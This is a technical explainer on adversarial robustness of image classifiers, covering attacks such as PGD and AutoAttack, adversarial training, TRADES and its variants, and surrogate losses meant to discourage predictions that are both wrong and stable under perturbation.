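# Loss functions that penalise confident and robust misclassification

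## What does it mean for a classifier to be robustly wrong?

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct labels of example inputs. Researchers working on robustness have mostly tried to build networks whose predictions stay the same under small, deliberate changes to the input. A classifier is robustly wrong about an input when its prediction is incorrect and stays the same under every such change. Some loss functions add a penalty for these errors, or for confident errors, in which the network assigns high probability to the wrong class.

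### Probabilities and adversarial examples

For an input x, a network with K classes computes K scores z_1, …, z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i(x) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities sum to 1. The predicted label, f(x), is the class with the largest one, and the size of that largest probability is the network's confidence. If y is the correct label, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

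CE(x, y) = −log p_y(x)

Cross-entropy loss is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

Networks with a low cross-entropy on ordinary photographs were surprisingly easy to fool. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount how two groups independently found that a tiny, well-chosen change to an input can flip the predicted class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. It looks the same as the original to a person, but the network misclassifies it.

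To make "tiny" precise, researchers fix a distance ε and allow any change within it. The set of permitted inputs is the perturbation ball. With the most common way of measuring distance, the L-infinity norm, the ball around x contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε:

B_ε(x) = {x′ : max over pixels of |x′ − x| ≤ ε}

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of bigger photographs. Pixel values in ordinary image files run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight steps. Researchers chose these limits so that the true label should be the same everywhere in the ball. If it is, a classifier that predicts the same label throughout the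 ball is either right at every point or wrong at every point.

### Attacks, and training against them

The usual way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x or at a random point of the ball, computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads out of the ball, a projection Π brings the image back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

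x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) )

where L is the loss and θ stands for the network's parameters. After some number of rounds, the attack has succeeded if the network mislabels the image it arrived at.

The same paper builds a training method on this search. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could reach inside each ball:

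min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over δ with |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, |δ| is its largest pixel change, and E_(x,y) is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each example and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed copy instead of the original. PGD may not find the true maximum, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, training lowers only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the method comes with no guarantee.

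Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. PGD proved less reliable against later defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When p_y is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so a prediction can look stable even though a better attack would change it.

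AutoAttack has become the standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size (one using the cross-entropy, the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the logits), a method that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the full set.

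A failed attack does not rule out that another attack would succeed, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that no point in the ball changes the label. They fail to cover some stable predictions but, barring statistical error in some methods, never cover a fragile one.

### Four kinds of prediction

Every prediction is either correct or wrong, and either stable or fragile. It is stable if the label stays the same everywhere in the perturbation ball, and fragile otherwise. The two properties are independent, which gives four groups: correct and stable, correct and fragile, wrong and stable, and wrong and fragile.

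The standard measures are averages over these groups. Write 1[…] for an indicator, which equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not, and let S(x) equal 1 if the prediction at x is stable and 0 otherwise. On a test set of n images,

natural accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i) = y_i] · S(x_i)

robust misclassification = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i] · S(x_i)

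Many papers use errors instead. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines natural error as the probability that the prediction is wrong at x, and robust error as the probability that it is wrong somewhere in the ball around x. Robust error is always at least as large as natural error because the ball includes x. It equals one minus robust accuracy and combines three of the four groups, so a correct prediction that an attacker can overturn counts as much as a wrong one that nothing in the ball can change.

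Suppose a model labels 1,000 test images as shown in the "before" column below, and further training then turns 50 of its stable errors into fragile ones without changing anything else.

| Prediction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 600 | 600 |
| Correct and fragile | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong and stable | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong and fragile | 80 | 130 |
| Natural accuracy | 85% | 85% |
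| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Robust misclassification | 7% | 2% |
| Stable predictions that are correct | 600 of 670 (89.6%) | 600 of 620 (96.8%) |

Neither accuracy changes. The model makes 150 mistakes both before and after the further training, so the training is worthless to a user who accepts every answer. It matters to someone who treats stability as a sign that an answer is safe to act on. Suppose the images are medical scans, and a hospital accepts the stable predictions and sends the fragile ones to a doctor. Before the further training, the hospital acted on 70 wrong answers. Now it acts on 20, but the doctor has 50 more scans to read.

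A program can test whether a prediction is stable at the moment of use, because stability depends only on the model and the input, but checking whether the prediction is correct requires a label that nobody has yet. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right, and that if the model is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only the same error nearby. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, likewise defines stability by how far a network's output stays the same when the input changes, without mentioning a correct answer.

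*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the normal use of a certificate: if it holds, "we can safely use the prediction", and if not, the system abstains, which means that it declines to answer. This rule is sound against adversarial tampering, its intended use, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the prediction is correct. In the paper's ImageNet experiment with a vision transformer, a large image model, 78.96% of predictions were certified as stable within a radius of 0.25 (in the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images), but only 55.23% were both certified and correct. The remaining 23.73% of all predictions were stable errors, so three in ten certified predictions were wrong.

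A larger radius excludes some of these. At 0.75, the certified share falls to 59.77% and about one in five certified predictions is wrong, but the share of images that are both certified and correct also falls, to 48.19%. The results also depend on the task. When the same researchers sorted news articles into four topics and certified against an edit of a single token (a word or a piece of one), 89.3% of predictions were stable and 84.7% were stable and correct, so roughly one in twenty certified predictions was wrong.

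*Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (Merkli, Bielik and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "robust inaccuracy" for stable errors and said that they create a "false sense of safety". *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) lists users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness among the security risks of certification.

Published results seldom show how many errors are stable. Leaderboards report natural and robust accuracy, which determine how many predictions are correct and stable and how many are correct and fragile, but give only the total number of wrong predictions. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports an average natural accuracy of 87.49% and robust accuracy of 53.44% across the 98 adversarially robust models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list. A model with exactly those scores is wrong on 12.51% of images. The share of its stable predictions that are correct could be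 anywhere from 81%, if all those errors are stable, to 100%, if none are. For the most robust model on the list, with 93.6% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy, the range is 92% to 100%.

Measuring robust misclassification requires a different attack from the one used to measure robust accuracy. The usual attack searches the ball around x for a point where the predicted label is not the true one. If the network is already wrong at x, the search stops there, without testing whether the wrong label holds across the ball. The second attack takes these wrong predictions and looks for any point in the ball where the label differs from the one the network gave at x. If it misses such a point, it inflates the count of robust errors, just as a failure of the usual attack inflates robust accuracy.

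### Stability is not confidence

Confidence is the probability a network gives a label at one point, while stability is whether that label stays the same across the ball around the point. A network can therefore give a high probability to an unstable label or a low probability to a stable one.

Ordinary networks are often confident in predictions that a small perturbation can change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255, so a perturbation within that limit can overturn every one of its correct predictions. Yet they note that standard networks often give their chosen label a probability of 95% or more. Robust networks are less confident, typically giving a probability of 60–70%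 on the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. Croce and colleagues also found that robust models are markedly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities suggest.

An error's confidence and its robustness are separate properties. In a hypothetical example, two networks mislabel a photograph of a truck as "ship". The first gives "ship" a probability of 0.99, but changing some pixels by two intensity levels turns its answer into "truck", so the error is confident but fragile. The second gives "ship" a probability of 0.45 and "truck" 0.35, and "ship" stays ahead at every point in the perturbation ball around the photograph. This second error is robust despite its low confidence, and a user who trusts stable predictions will accept it.

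There is a link between the two properties, but it runs through the sensitivity of the network. Let L now be the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the input. In the L2 norm, the theorem that Brau and colleagues present guarantees that the label cannot change within a radius of

(largest score − second-largest score) / (L · √2)

If the gap between the scores is 2 and the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the guaranteed radius is 1.41. If L is 1,000, the radius is only 0.0014, even though the gap is the same and so, in a two-class problem, is the confidence. The usual training methods leave L unknown, and the estimates that take little compute are very large, so for most networks a wide gap guarantees only a tiny radius.

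The difference between confidence and stability is clearest when the logits are rescaled, as Croce and Hein did to show how PGD can be misled. Dividing every logit by ten changes no label, because the largest stays the largest, so the same predictions remain stable. But confidence can change a great deal. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, it drops from 99.3% to 62.2%. A training penalty could therefore make a network far less confident in its wrong answers without making any stable error fragile.

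## Why does adversarial training leave errors that are stable?

Adversarial training makes a network's predictions harder to change, including some of the wrong ones. In the plain version, by Mądry and colleagues, the loss always pushes the network towards the true label. Stable errors remain when the network fails to learn that label, or when a new image falls deep inside the wrong class's region. TRADES, a widely used variant, adds a loss term that can decrease when an error becomes stable. Several later papers argue that adversarial training of either kind smooths networks more than robustness requires.

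### How TRADES splits robust error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, starts from an identity. If a prediction is wrong somewhere in the perturbation ball, then either it is already wrong at x, or it is right at x and some perturbation overturns it. So

robust error = natural error + boundary error

where boundary error is the probability that a prediction is correct but fragile:

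boundary error = E[ 1[f(x) = y] · (1 − S(x)) ]

For the 1,000 test images in the earlier table, the robust error of 40% is the sum of 15% natural error and 25% boundary error. Natural error includes both stable and fragile errors, and the identity has no separate term for the stable ones.

The TRADES loss has one part for each kind of error. In its usual form it is

CE(x, y) + β · max over x′ in B_ε(x) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

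The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second is a consistency term, built on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when p and q are the same. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets how much consistency counts relative to accuracy.

Each training step first searches for the x′ whose output diverges most from the output at x. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so the algorithm starts the search from x plus a tiny amount of random noise. It then takes several PGD steps to increase the divergence. With x′ fixed, it updates the network's parameters to lower the sum of the two parts.

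The paper tested a range of weights, β, for the consistency term on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. At β = 0.1, natural accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy, measured with a 20-step PGD attack, was 26.53%. At β = 5, they were 81.72% and 50.64%. The heavier weight made correct predictions much more stable, as the term was meant to do, and boundary error fell from 64.78% to 31.08%. But natural error more than doubled, from 8.69% to 18.28%, and the paper does not report how many of those errors were stable.

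### The missing label

Boundary error depends on the true label because it covers only correct predictions. The label drops out when the derivation replaces boundary error with the consistency term, which gradient descent can minimise. The probability that a prediction is correct and fragile cannot exceed the probability that it is fragile, and the consistency term stands in for an upper bound on the probability that it is fragile. This step is legitimate if the aim is to bound robust error, but the bound also covers predictions that are wrong and fragile.

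The paper mentions the missing label as an advantage. Because the term "does not depend on the label Y", engineers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The missing label is less helpful when the network gets an image wrong. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.7 for "ship" and 0.3 for "truck", and the search finds a perturbed copy with 0.4 for "ship" and 0.6 for "truck". The cross-entropy is 1.20 and the divergence is 0.18. With β = 6, a common setting, the total loss is 2.31.

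Training can remove the disagreement by making both predictions wrong or both correct. If the network learns to give the perturbed copy the same 0.7 for "ship", the loss falls to 1.20 and the error becomes more stable. If it learns to give both images 0.6 for "truck", the loss falls to 0.51. The consistency term is zero in both cases, so the correct answer has the lower loss only because of the cross-entropy. Where the true label is hard to learn, agreement on "ship" may be the easier way to reduce the loss.

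Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, identified this problem. TRADES improves robustness by pushing the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, away from the training images. If the network misclassifies an image, they argued, the consistency term still pushes the boundary away from it, which can stop the cross-entropy from correcting the mistake. They proposed using the true label in both parts of the loss:

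α · CE(x, y) + β · max over x′ in B_ε(x) of CE(x′, y)

The difference is clearest if indicators replace the smooth functions and all weights equal 1. The plain adversarial training loss is then 1 for any input with a wrong prediction somewhere in its ball. TRADES adds 1 if the prediction at x is wrong and another 1 if the prediction changes anywhere in the ball. The loss of Li and colleagues also adds 1 if the prediction at x is wrong, but it adds the second 1 if the prediction is wrong anywhere in the ball.

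| Prediction | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | Label in both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and fragile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and stable | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong and fragile | 1 | 2 | 2 |

TRADES penalises a fragile error twice as heavily as a stable one. In the TRADES column, the average penalty rises from 0.48 to 0.53 after the further training in the earlier example, which made 50 stable errors fragile. The objective therefore favours the model with more stable errors. The average penalty stays at 0.40 under plain adversarial training and at 0.55 under the third loss, so these two losses don't encourage stable errors, but they don't penalise them more heavily than fragile ones either.

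The proof that Li and colleagues gave for their loss assigns probability zero to inputs that are misclassified at x but classified correctly at x′, because their attack searches only for wrong answers. The attack in TRADES searches for a prediction at x′ that differs from the one at x, so on a misclassified image it may well find the right answer. Despite this gap in the proof, they are still right that TRADES penalises errors that persist under attack less than a loss with the label in both parts does.

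Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a small ResNet with added noise. At β = 8, TRADES reached 75.82% natural accuracy and 46.95% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, while the two-label loss reached 79.31% and 48.02%. At β = 1, natural accuracy was similar, at 84.49% for TRADES and 83.47% for the two-label loss, but accuracy under attack was 34.81% and 43.86%. This suggests that the missing label worsens TRADES's results, though the attack was weaker than AutoAttack, and equal values of β do not necessarily give robustness equal weight in the two losses. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the network's remaining errors became less stable.

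*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a toy problem in which a very heavy consistency weight pushes TRADES towards a classifier whose errors are all stable. The inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches between two classes at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because every input lies within ε of a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time but has no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The TRADES solution tends towards this constant classifier as β grows. The example is artificial because a permitted perturbation can change the true label. The perturbation limits used for photographs are meant to prevent this.

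Consistency alone does not prevent this outcome in any classification task. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects a definition of robustness based only on local consistency because a classifier that always predicts one class is perfectly consistent, whatever its accuracy. With ten equally common classes, 90% of that classifier's predictions would be stable errors. TRADES avoids this extreme through its cross-entropy term. MART, a later method, multiplies the consistency term by 1 − p_y(x), so the term has the most weight on images the network gets wrong.

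### Plain adversarial training and the examples it fails to fit

On a misclassified image x, the attack in plain adversarial training usually finds a nearby point where the network is even more wrong, and the training step moves the output there towards the true label. The loss compares this output with the true label, not with the network's own answer at x, so making the error stable does not lower the loss.

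Adversarial training can still leave some training images misclassified. *TART* (2024) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which even very large networks ran short of capacity during adversarial training, because the method smooths them so heavily. The network has to fit a whole ball of inputs around each training image, not just the image itself. If it cannot fit them all, some images end up inside a smooth region that belongs to another class.

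*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tracks what happens to misclassified training images in fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with one large gradient step. It sorts images into five cases. Under attack, a correctly classified image either keeps its label or loses it, and a misclassified image keeps its wrong label, switches to the true one, or switches to another wrong one.

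Gui and colleagues plotted the number of images in each case for every epoch (one pass through the training data) as a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Training broke down at epoch 91. The attack overturned far fewer correct predictions than before, and most of the misclassified images switched to their true label when attacked, which they call label flipping. The perturbations had stopped making the task harder, and the network lost its robustness to multi-step attacks, although its accuracy on clean images barely changed.

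The number of misclassified training images that keep their wrong label under the attack approximates the number of stable errors, but it is an upper limit. The attack takes a single step that raises the loss on the true label. When an image is already misclassified, this step tends to strengthen the wrong label, so the image can keep that label here and still lose it under an attack designed to change it.

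The same researchers tested how misclassified images affect training by perturbing only the correctly classified images, only the misclassified ones, or all of them. Perturbing only the misclassified images made training unstable and lowered robust accuracy. But leaving them unperturbed gave lower robust accuracy than perturbing all images.

### Does the standard definition demand too much smoothness?

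Some researchers trace the problem to the definition of robustness that adversarial training uses. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, begin with the true probabilities of the labels, p_d(y|x), which need not be 0 or 1. A blurred photograph might be a cat with probability 0.6, and a slightly sharper version of it a cat with probability 0.8. Written with KL divergence, the standard robust error is

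E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

where p_θ is the network's output. It compares the network's answer at x′ with the truth at x. A network that correctly gave 0.6 for the blurred photograph and 0.8 for the sharper one would incur a loss for the difference. By this measure, the true probabilities themselves are not an optimal classifier, which Pang and colleagues regard as a paradox.

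Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares the network with the truth at the same point:

E[ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(·|x′) ‖ p_θ(·|x′) ) ]

The best possible classifier is now the one that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere. The loss still takes the maximum over each ball, so training still concentrates on the worst point in it. In a one-dimensional toy problem with 60,000 training pairs, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained on the standard error did not.

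Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so engineers cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let C be the average, over images, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and at any point in its ball. Then

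| R_standard − C | ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_standard + C

Training on the standard error can lower SCORE at first, as the right-hand side allows. But once the standard error falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit on SCORE, given by the left-hand side, because the network has become smoother than the data. In another toy run, where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 steps and then rose while the standard error kept falling.

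Their method replaces the KL divergence in existing losses with the squared difference between probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised the natural accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.50%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. For plain adversarial training, natural accuracy fell from 82.46% to 82.13%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.39% to 49.41%. The gain for TRADES fits the argument that its usual consistency term smooths too much, but it could also come from other effects of changing the loss function.

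Replacing cross-entropy with squared error could reduce excess smoothness but leave some confident mistakes uncorrected. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so badly misclassified images keep a strong influence on training. Squared error is bounded, and its gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain of a wrong class.

Pang and colleagues object to assuming that class probabilities are constant throughout the ball, but they accept that the true label is constant and assume so for testing. Under that assumption, the yes-or-no version of SCORE is identical to the usual robust error, and it treats stable and fragile errors the same way.

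### Margins that extend too far

An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Adversarial training needs a margin of at least ε around each correctly classified image. But Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it increases the margin unnecessarily along certain adversarial directions, and that this hurts accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports this excess and attributes part of the accuracy loss to it.

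A wide margin around one image can produce a stable error at another, as a hypothetical example shows. A training image of a cat lies at 0 and a test image of a dog at 28 on the straight line between them, with distance measured in steps of 1/255 and ε = 8. The decision boundary lies somewhere to the right of the cat.

| Position of the boundary | Prediction for the dog image |
|---|---|
| 8 to 20 | Correct and stable |
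| 20 to 28 | Correct and fragile |
| 28 to 36 | Wrong and fragile |
| Beyond 36 | Wrong and stable along this line |

The cat is safe in all four cases. Every step beyond 20 gives it protection it does not need and leaves the dog worse off. The dog is a test image, so training does not use its label to move the boundary back. The same could happen under plain adversarial training, whose loss always includes the true label, but only for the training images.

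Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as TRADES with an extra term for "helper" images, each constructed as

x_helper = x + 2(x′ − x)

The helper lies in the same direction from x as the adversarial example x′ but twice as far away, so it can be outside the perturbation ball. A second network, trained only on clean images, labels it. Training the robust network to predict a different class there stops the region around x with the same predicted class from extending much further than necessary.

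According to its abstract, HAT improves accuracy noticeably "without compromising robustness". Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, list it at 59.19% natural accuracy and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Their own run of TRADES with the same type of network reached 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's natural accuracy is thus 3.8 points higher and its AutoAttack accuracy 0.8 points lower, though the two results come from different experiments. Shorter margins should turn some stable errors into fragile or correct predictions, but the evidence for HAT is based on margins and accuracy, not on a count of stable errors.

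### Too much consistency on hard examples

Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that the images a network fails on are the ones it has learned better, whereas many attempts to improve adversarial training assume that it has not learned them well enough. They measured the mean squared difference between a network's logits on each clean image and on its perturbed copy, and compared the images that the network still classified correctly after the attack with those it got wrong.

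When a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was tested with random noise, its logits changed more on the images it misclassified than on those it classified correctly, as one would expect. After adversarial training, with PGD as the test attack, they changed less on the misclassified images. The researchers found the same pattern with two other networks, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet. They concluded that adversarial training had already made the outputs on the misclassified images very consistent, and that the errors occurred because the decision boundary was in the wrong place.

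This may not be evidence of stable errors, because the failures include images that the attack flipped as well as images that were wrong from the start. In Wang and Liu's main results for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy is 82.92% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack is 50.61%. About 49% of images are therefore misclassified after the attack, and about 17% were wrong before it, so roughly a third of the failures needed no change in the logits. A small change in the logits would be consistent with stable errors on those images, but on the rest it would mean only that they were close to the boundary. Separate averages for the two groups would distinguish these explanations, but the paper combines them.

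The measure also depends on the size of the logits. If a network produces smaller logits for difficult images, the same relative change gives a smaller squared difference, even when the label is no more stable.

Wang and Liu's method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), encourages the outputs to change at a steady rate as the perturbation grows. It takes a point x̃ part of the way from x to the adversarial example x′, at x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), and adds to the usual loss the mean squared difference between

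( z(x̃) − z(x) ) / α and ( z(x′) − z(x̃) ) / (1 − α)

where z stands for the logits. At the default α = 0.5, the penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the two ends. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RPAT raised natural accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. With TRADES it raised natural accuracy by 0.35 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.15.

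The penalty allows the logits to change but does not require them to. If the logits are the same at all three points, both expressions are zero and so is the penalty. A flat, stable error therefore incurs no penalty, and only the rest of the loss, which uses the label, discourages it.

*Robust Alignment* extends the argument with an experiment on correctly classified images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues defined these as images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation, 0.8/255 instead of 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the perturbation for this group reduced to 0.8/255 or to zero. The network's final robustness hardly changed, and a suitable perturbation improved its natural accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the other correctly classified images severely damaged robustness.

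Full-strength attacks on images near the boundary thus seem to reduce accuracy and add little robustness. The researchers never perturbed misclassified images, so the experiment does not show what attacks on those images do. Gui and colleagues' comparison suggests that whether misclassified images are perturbed matters, at least in single-step training.

The resulting method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary and adds a new consistency term. RAAT takes two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, finds an adversarial example for each, and blends the two adversarial examples. The new term trains the network so that its output on this blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% natural accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared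 with 82.92% and 46.74% for plain adversarial training. The target of the new term is again the network's own output, so if the network mislabels both versions of an image, the term trains it to mislabel the blend.

### From excess smoothness to stable errors

These papers give good reason to think that adversarial training can reduce accuracy by smoothing a network too much. None of them directly tests the further claim that the additional errors are stable. Gui and colleagues come closest by counting the misclassified images that keep their label under attack, but the attack they used was not designed to change that label. The other papers support their methods mainly with natural accuracy and accuracy under attack.

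Those figures do not even show which of the two main training methods leaves more stable errors. In Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, TRADES misclassifies 20.33% of clean test images and plain adversarial training misclassifies 17.08%. If the same fraction of errors were stable in both, TRADES would have more stable errors, and there is reason to expect its fraction to be higher because its robustness term does not use the true label. But the results are also compatible with TRADES having fewer. If half of its errors were stable and three-quarters of the other network's were, stable errors would make up 10.2% of test images for TRADES and 12.8% for plain adversarial training.

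## How can a yes-or-no measure of error be made trainable?

The most direct way to discourage stable errors would be to add robust misclassification to the training loss, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually with the network's parameters, and robust misclassification counts each image as either 1 or 0. Engineers therefore replace the count with a smooth function. The choice of function affects which images the penalty acts on and whether training corrects an error or only makes it less stable.

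### A count has no slope

Gradient descent computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In the earlier example, the model gave a photograph of a truck probabilities of 0.7 for "ship" and 0.3 for "truck". A tiny change in the parameters might raise the 0.3 to 0.301. The predicted label is still "ship", so the indicator of error is still 1 and its derivative is 0. The only exception is when two classes tie exactly, because the indicator jumps there and has no derivative.

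For this reason, methods that rely on gradients cannot minimise the number of errors, as Frank (2025) notes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) point out in their corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that minimising this number directly is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

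Engineers minimise a surrogate loss instead of the yes-or-no error itself. A good surrogate is differentiable and never smaller than the indicator, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so an average surrogate loss of 0.05 guarantees an error rate of at most 5%.

For a single image, robust misclassification is a product of two indicators:

1[f(x) ≠ y] · S(x)

Training can bring the product to 0 by correcting the prediction or by making it fragile. Each indicator needs its own replacement.

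### Replacing "wrong"

If a prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as high as p_y, the probability of the true label. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so p_y is at most 1/2. Every error therefore has 2(1 − p_y) ≥ 1 and −log₂ p_y ≥ 1. Neither quantity is ever negative, so both are upper bounds on the indicator for every prediction:

1[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ 2(1 − p_y(x))

1[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ −log₂ p_y(x)

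The first bound is 2(1 − p_y), where 1 − p_y is the soft error weight that MART also uses. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy divided by ln 2 (about 0.693).

| p_y | 2(1 − p_y) | −log₂ p_y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 6.64 |

The two bounds are close for most predictions but differ greatly for confident errors. As the true label's logit rises, the soft error weight falls at a rate of p_y(1 − p_y) and the cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − p_y. When the network gives the true label a probability p_y of 0.01, these rates are about 0.01 and 0.99. Training on the soft error weight therefore barely corrects a network that is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

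The soft error weight, 1 − p_y, can also be higher for a correct prediction than for an error. Every error has p_y ≤ 1/2, but so do some correct predictions when there are three or more classes. Suppose the first label is true. A prediction with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is correct and has a weight of 0.6, while one with probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0) is wrong and has a weight of 0.55. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a weight of almost 0.9.

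This matters for robust networks because their probabilities tend to be low. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 published CIFAR-10 models. Their average confidence was 0.666, excluding two models with unusually high confidence and two with unusually low. If such a network classifies 830 of 1,000 images correctly with an average p_y of 0.67, and misclassifies the other 170 with an average p_y of 0.2, the correct predictions have a total weight of 274 and the errors 136. Two-thirds of the weight therefore falls on images the network gets right.

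Comparing the true label only with its strongest rival avoids this. If p_r is the highest probability of any other class, the ratio

p_r / (p_r + p_y)

is at least 1/2 for every error and, ties aside, below 1/2 for every correct prediction. It is 0.43 for the correct prediction above and 0.55 for the wrong one.

### Hard and soft gates

In the product, the factor for "wrong" acts as a gate that sets how heavily the loss penalises an image's stability. A hard gate is the indicator itself, which multiplies the penalty by 1 if the current prediction is wrong and by 0 otherwise. It needs no derivative because it only selects images. A soft gate multiplies the penalty by a smooth weight such as 1 − p_y.

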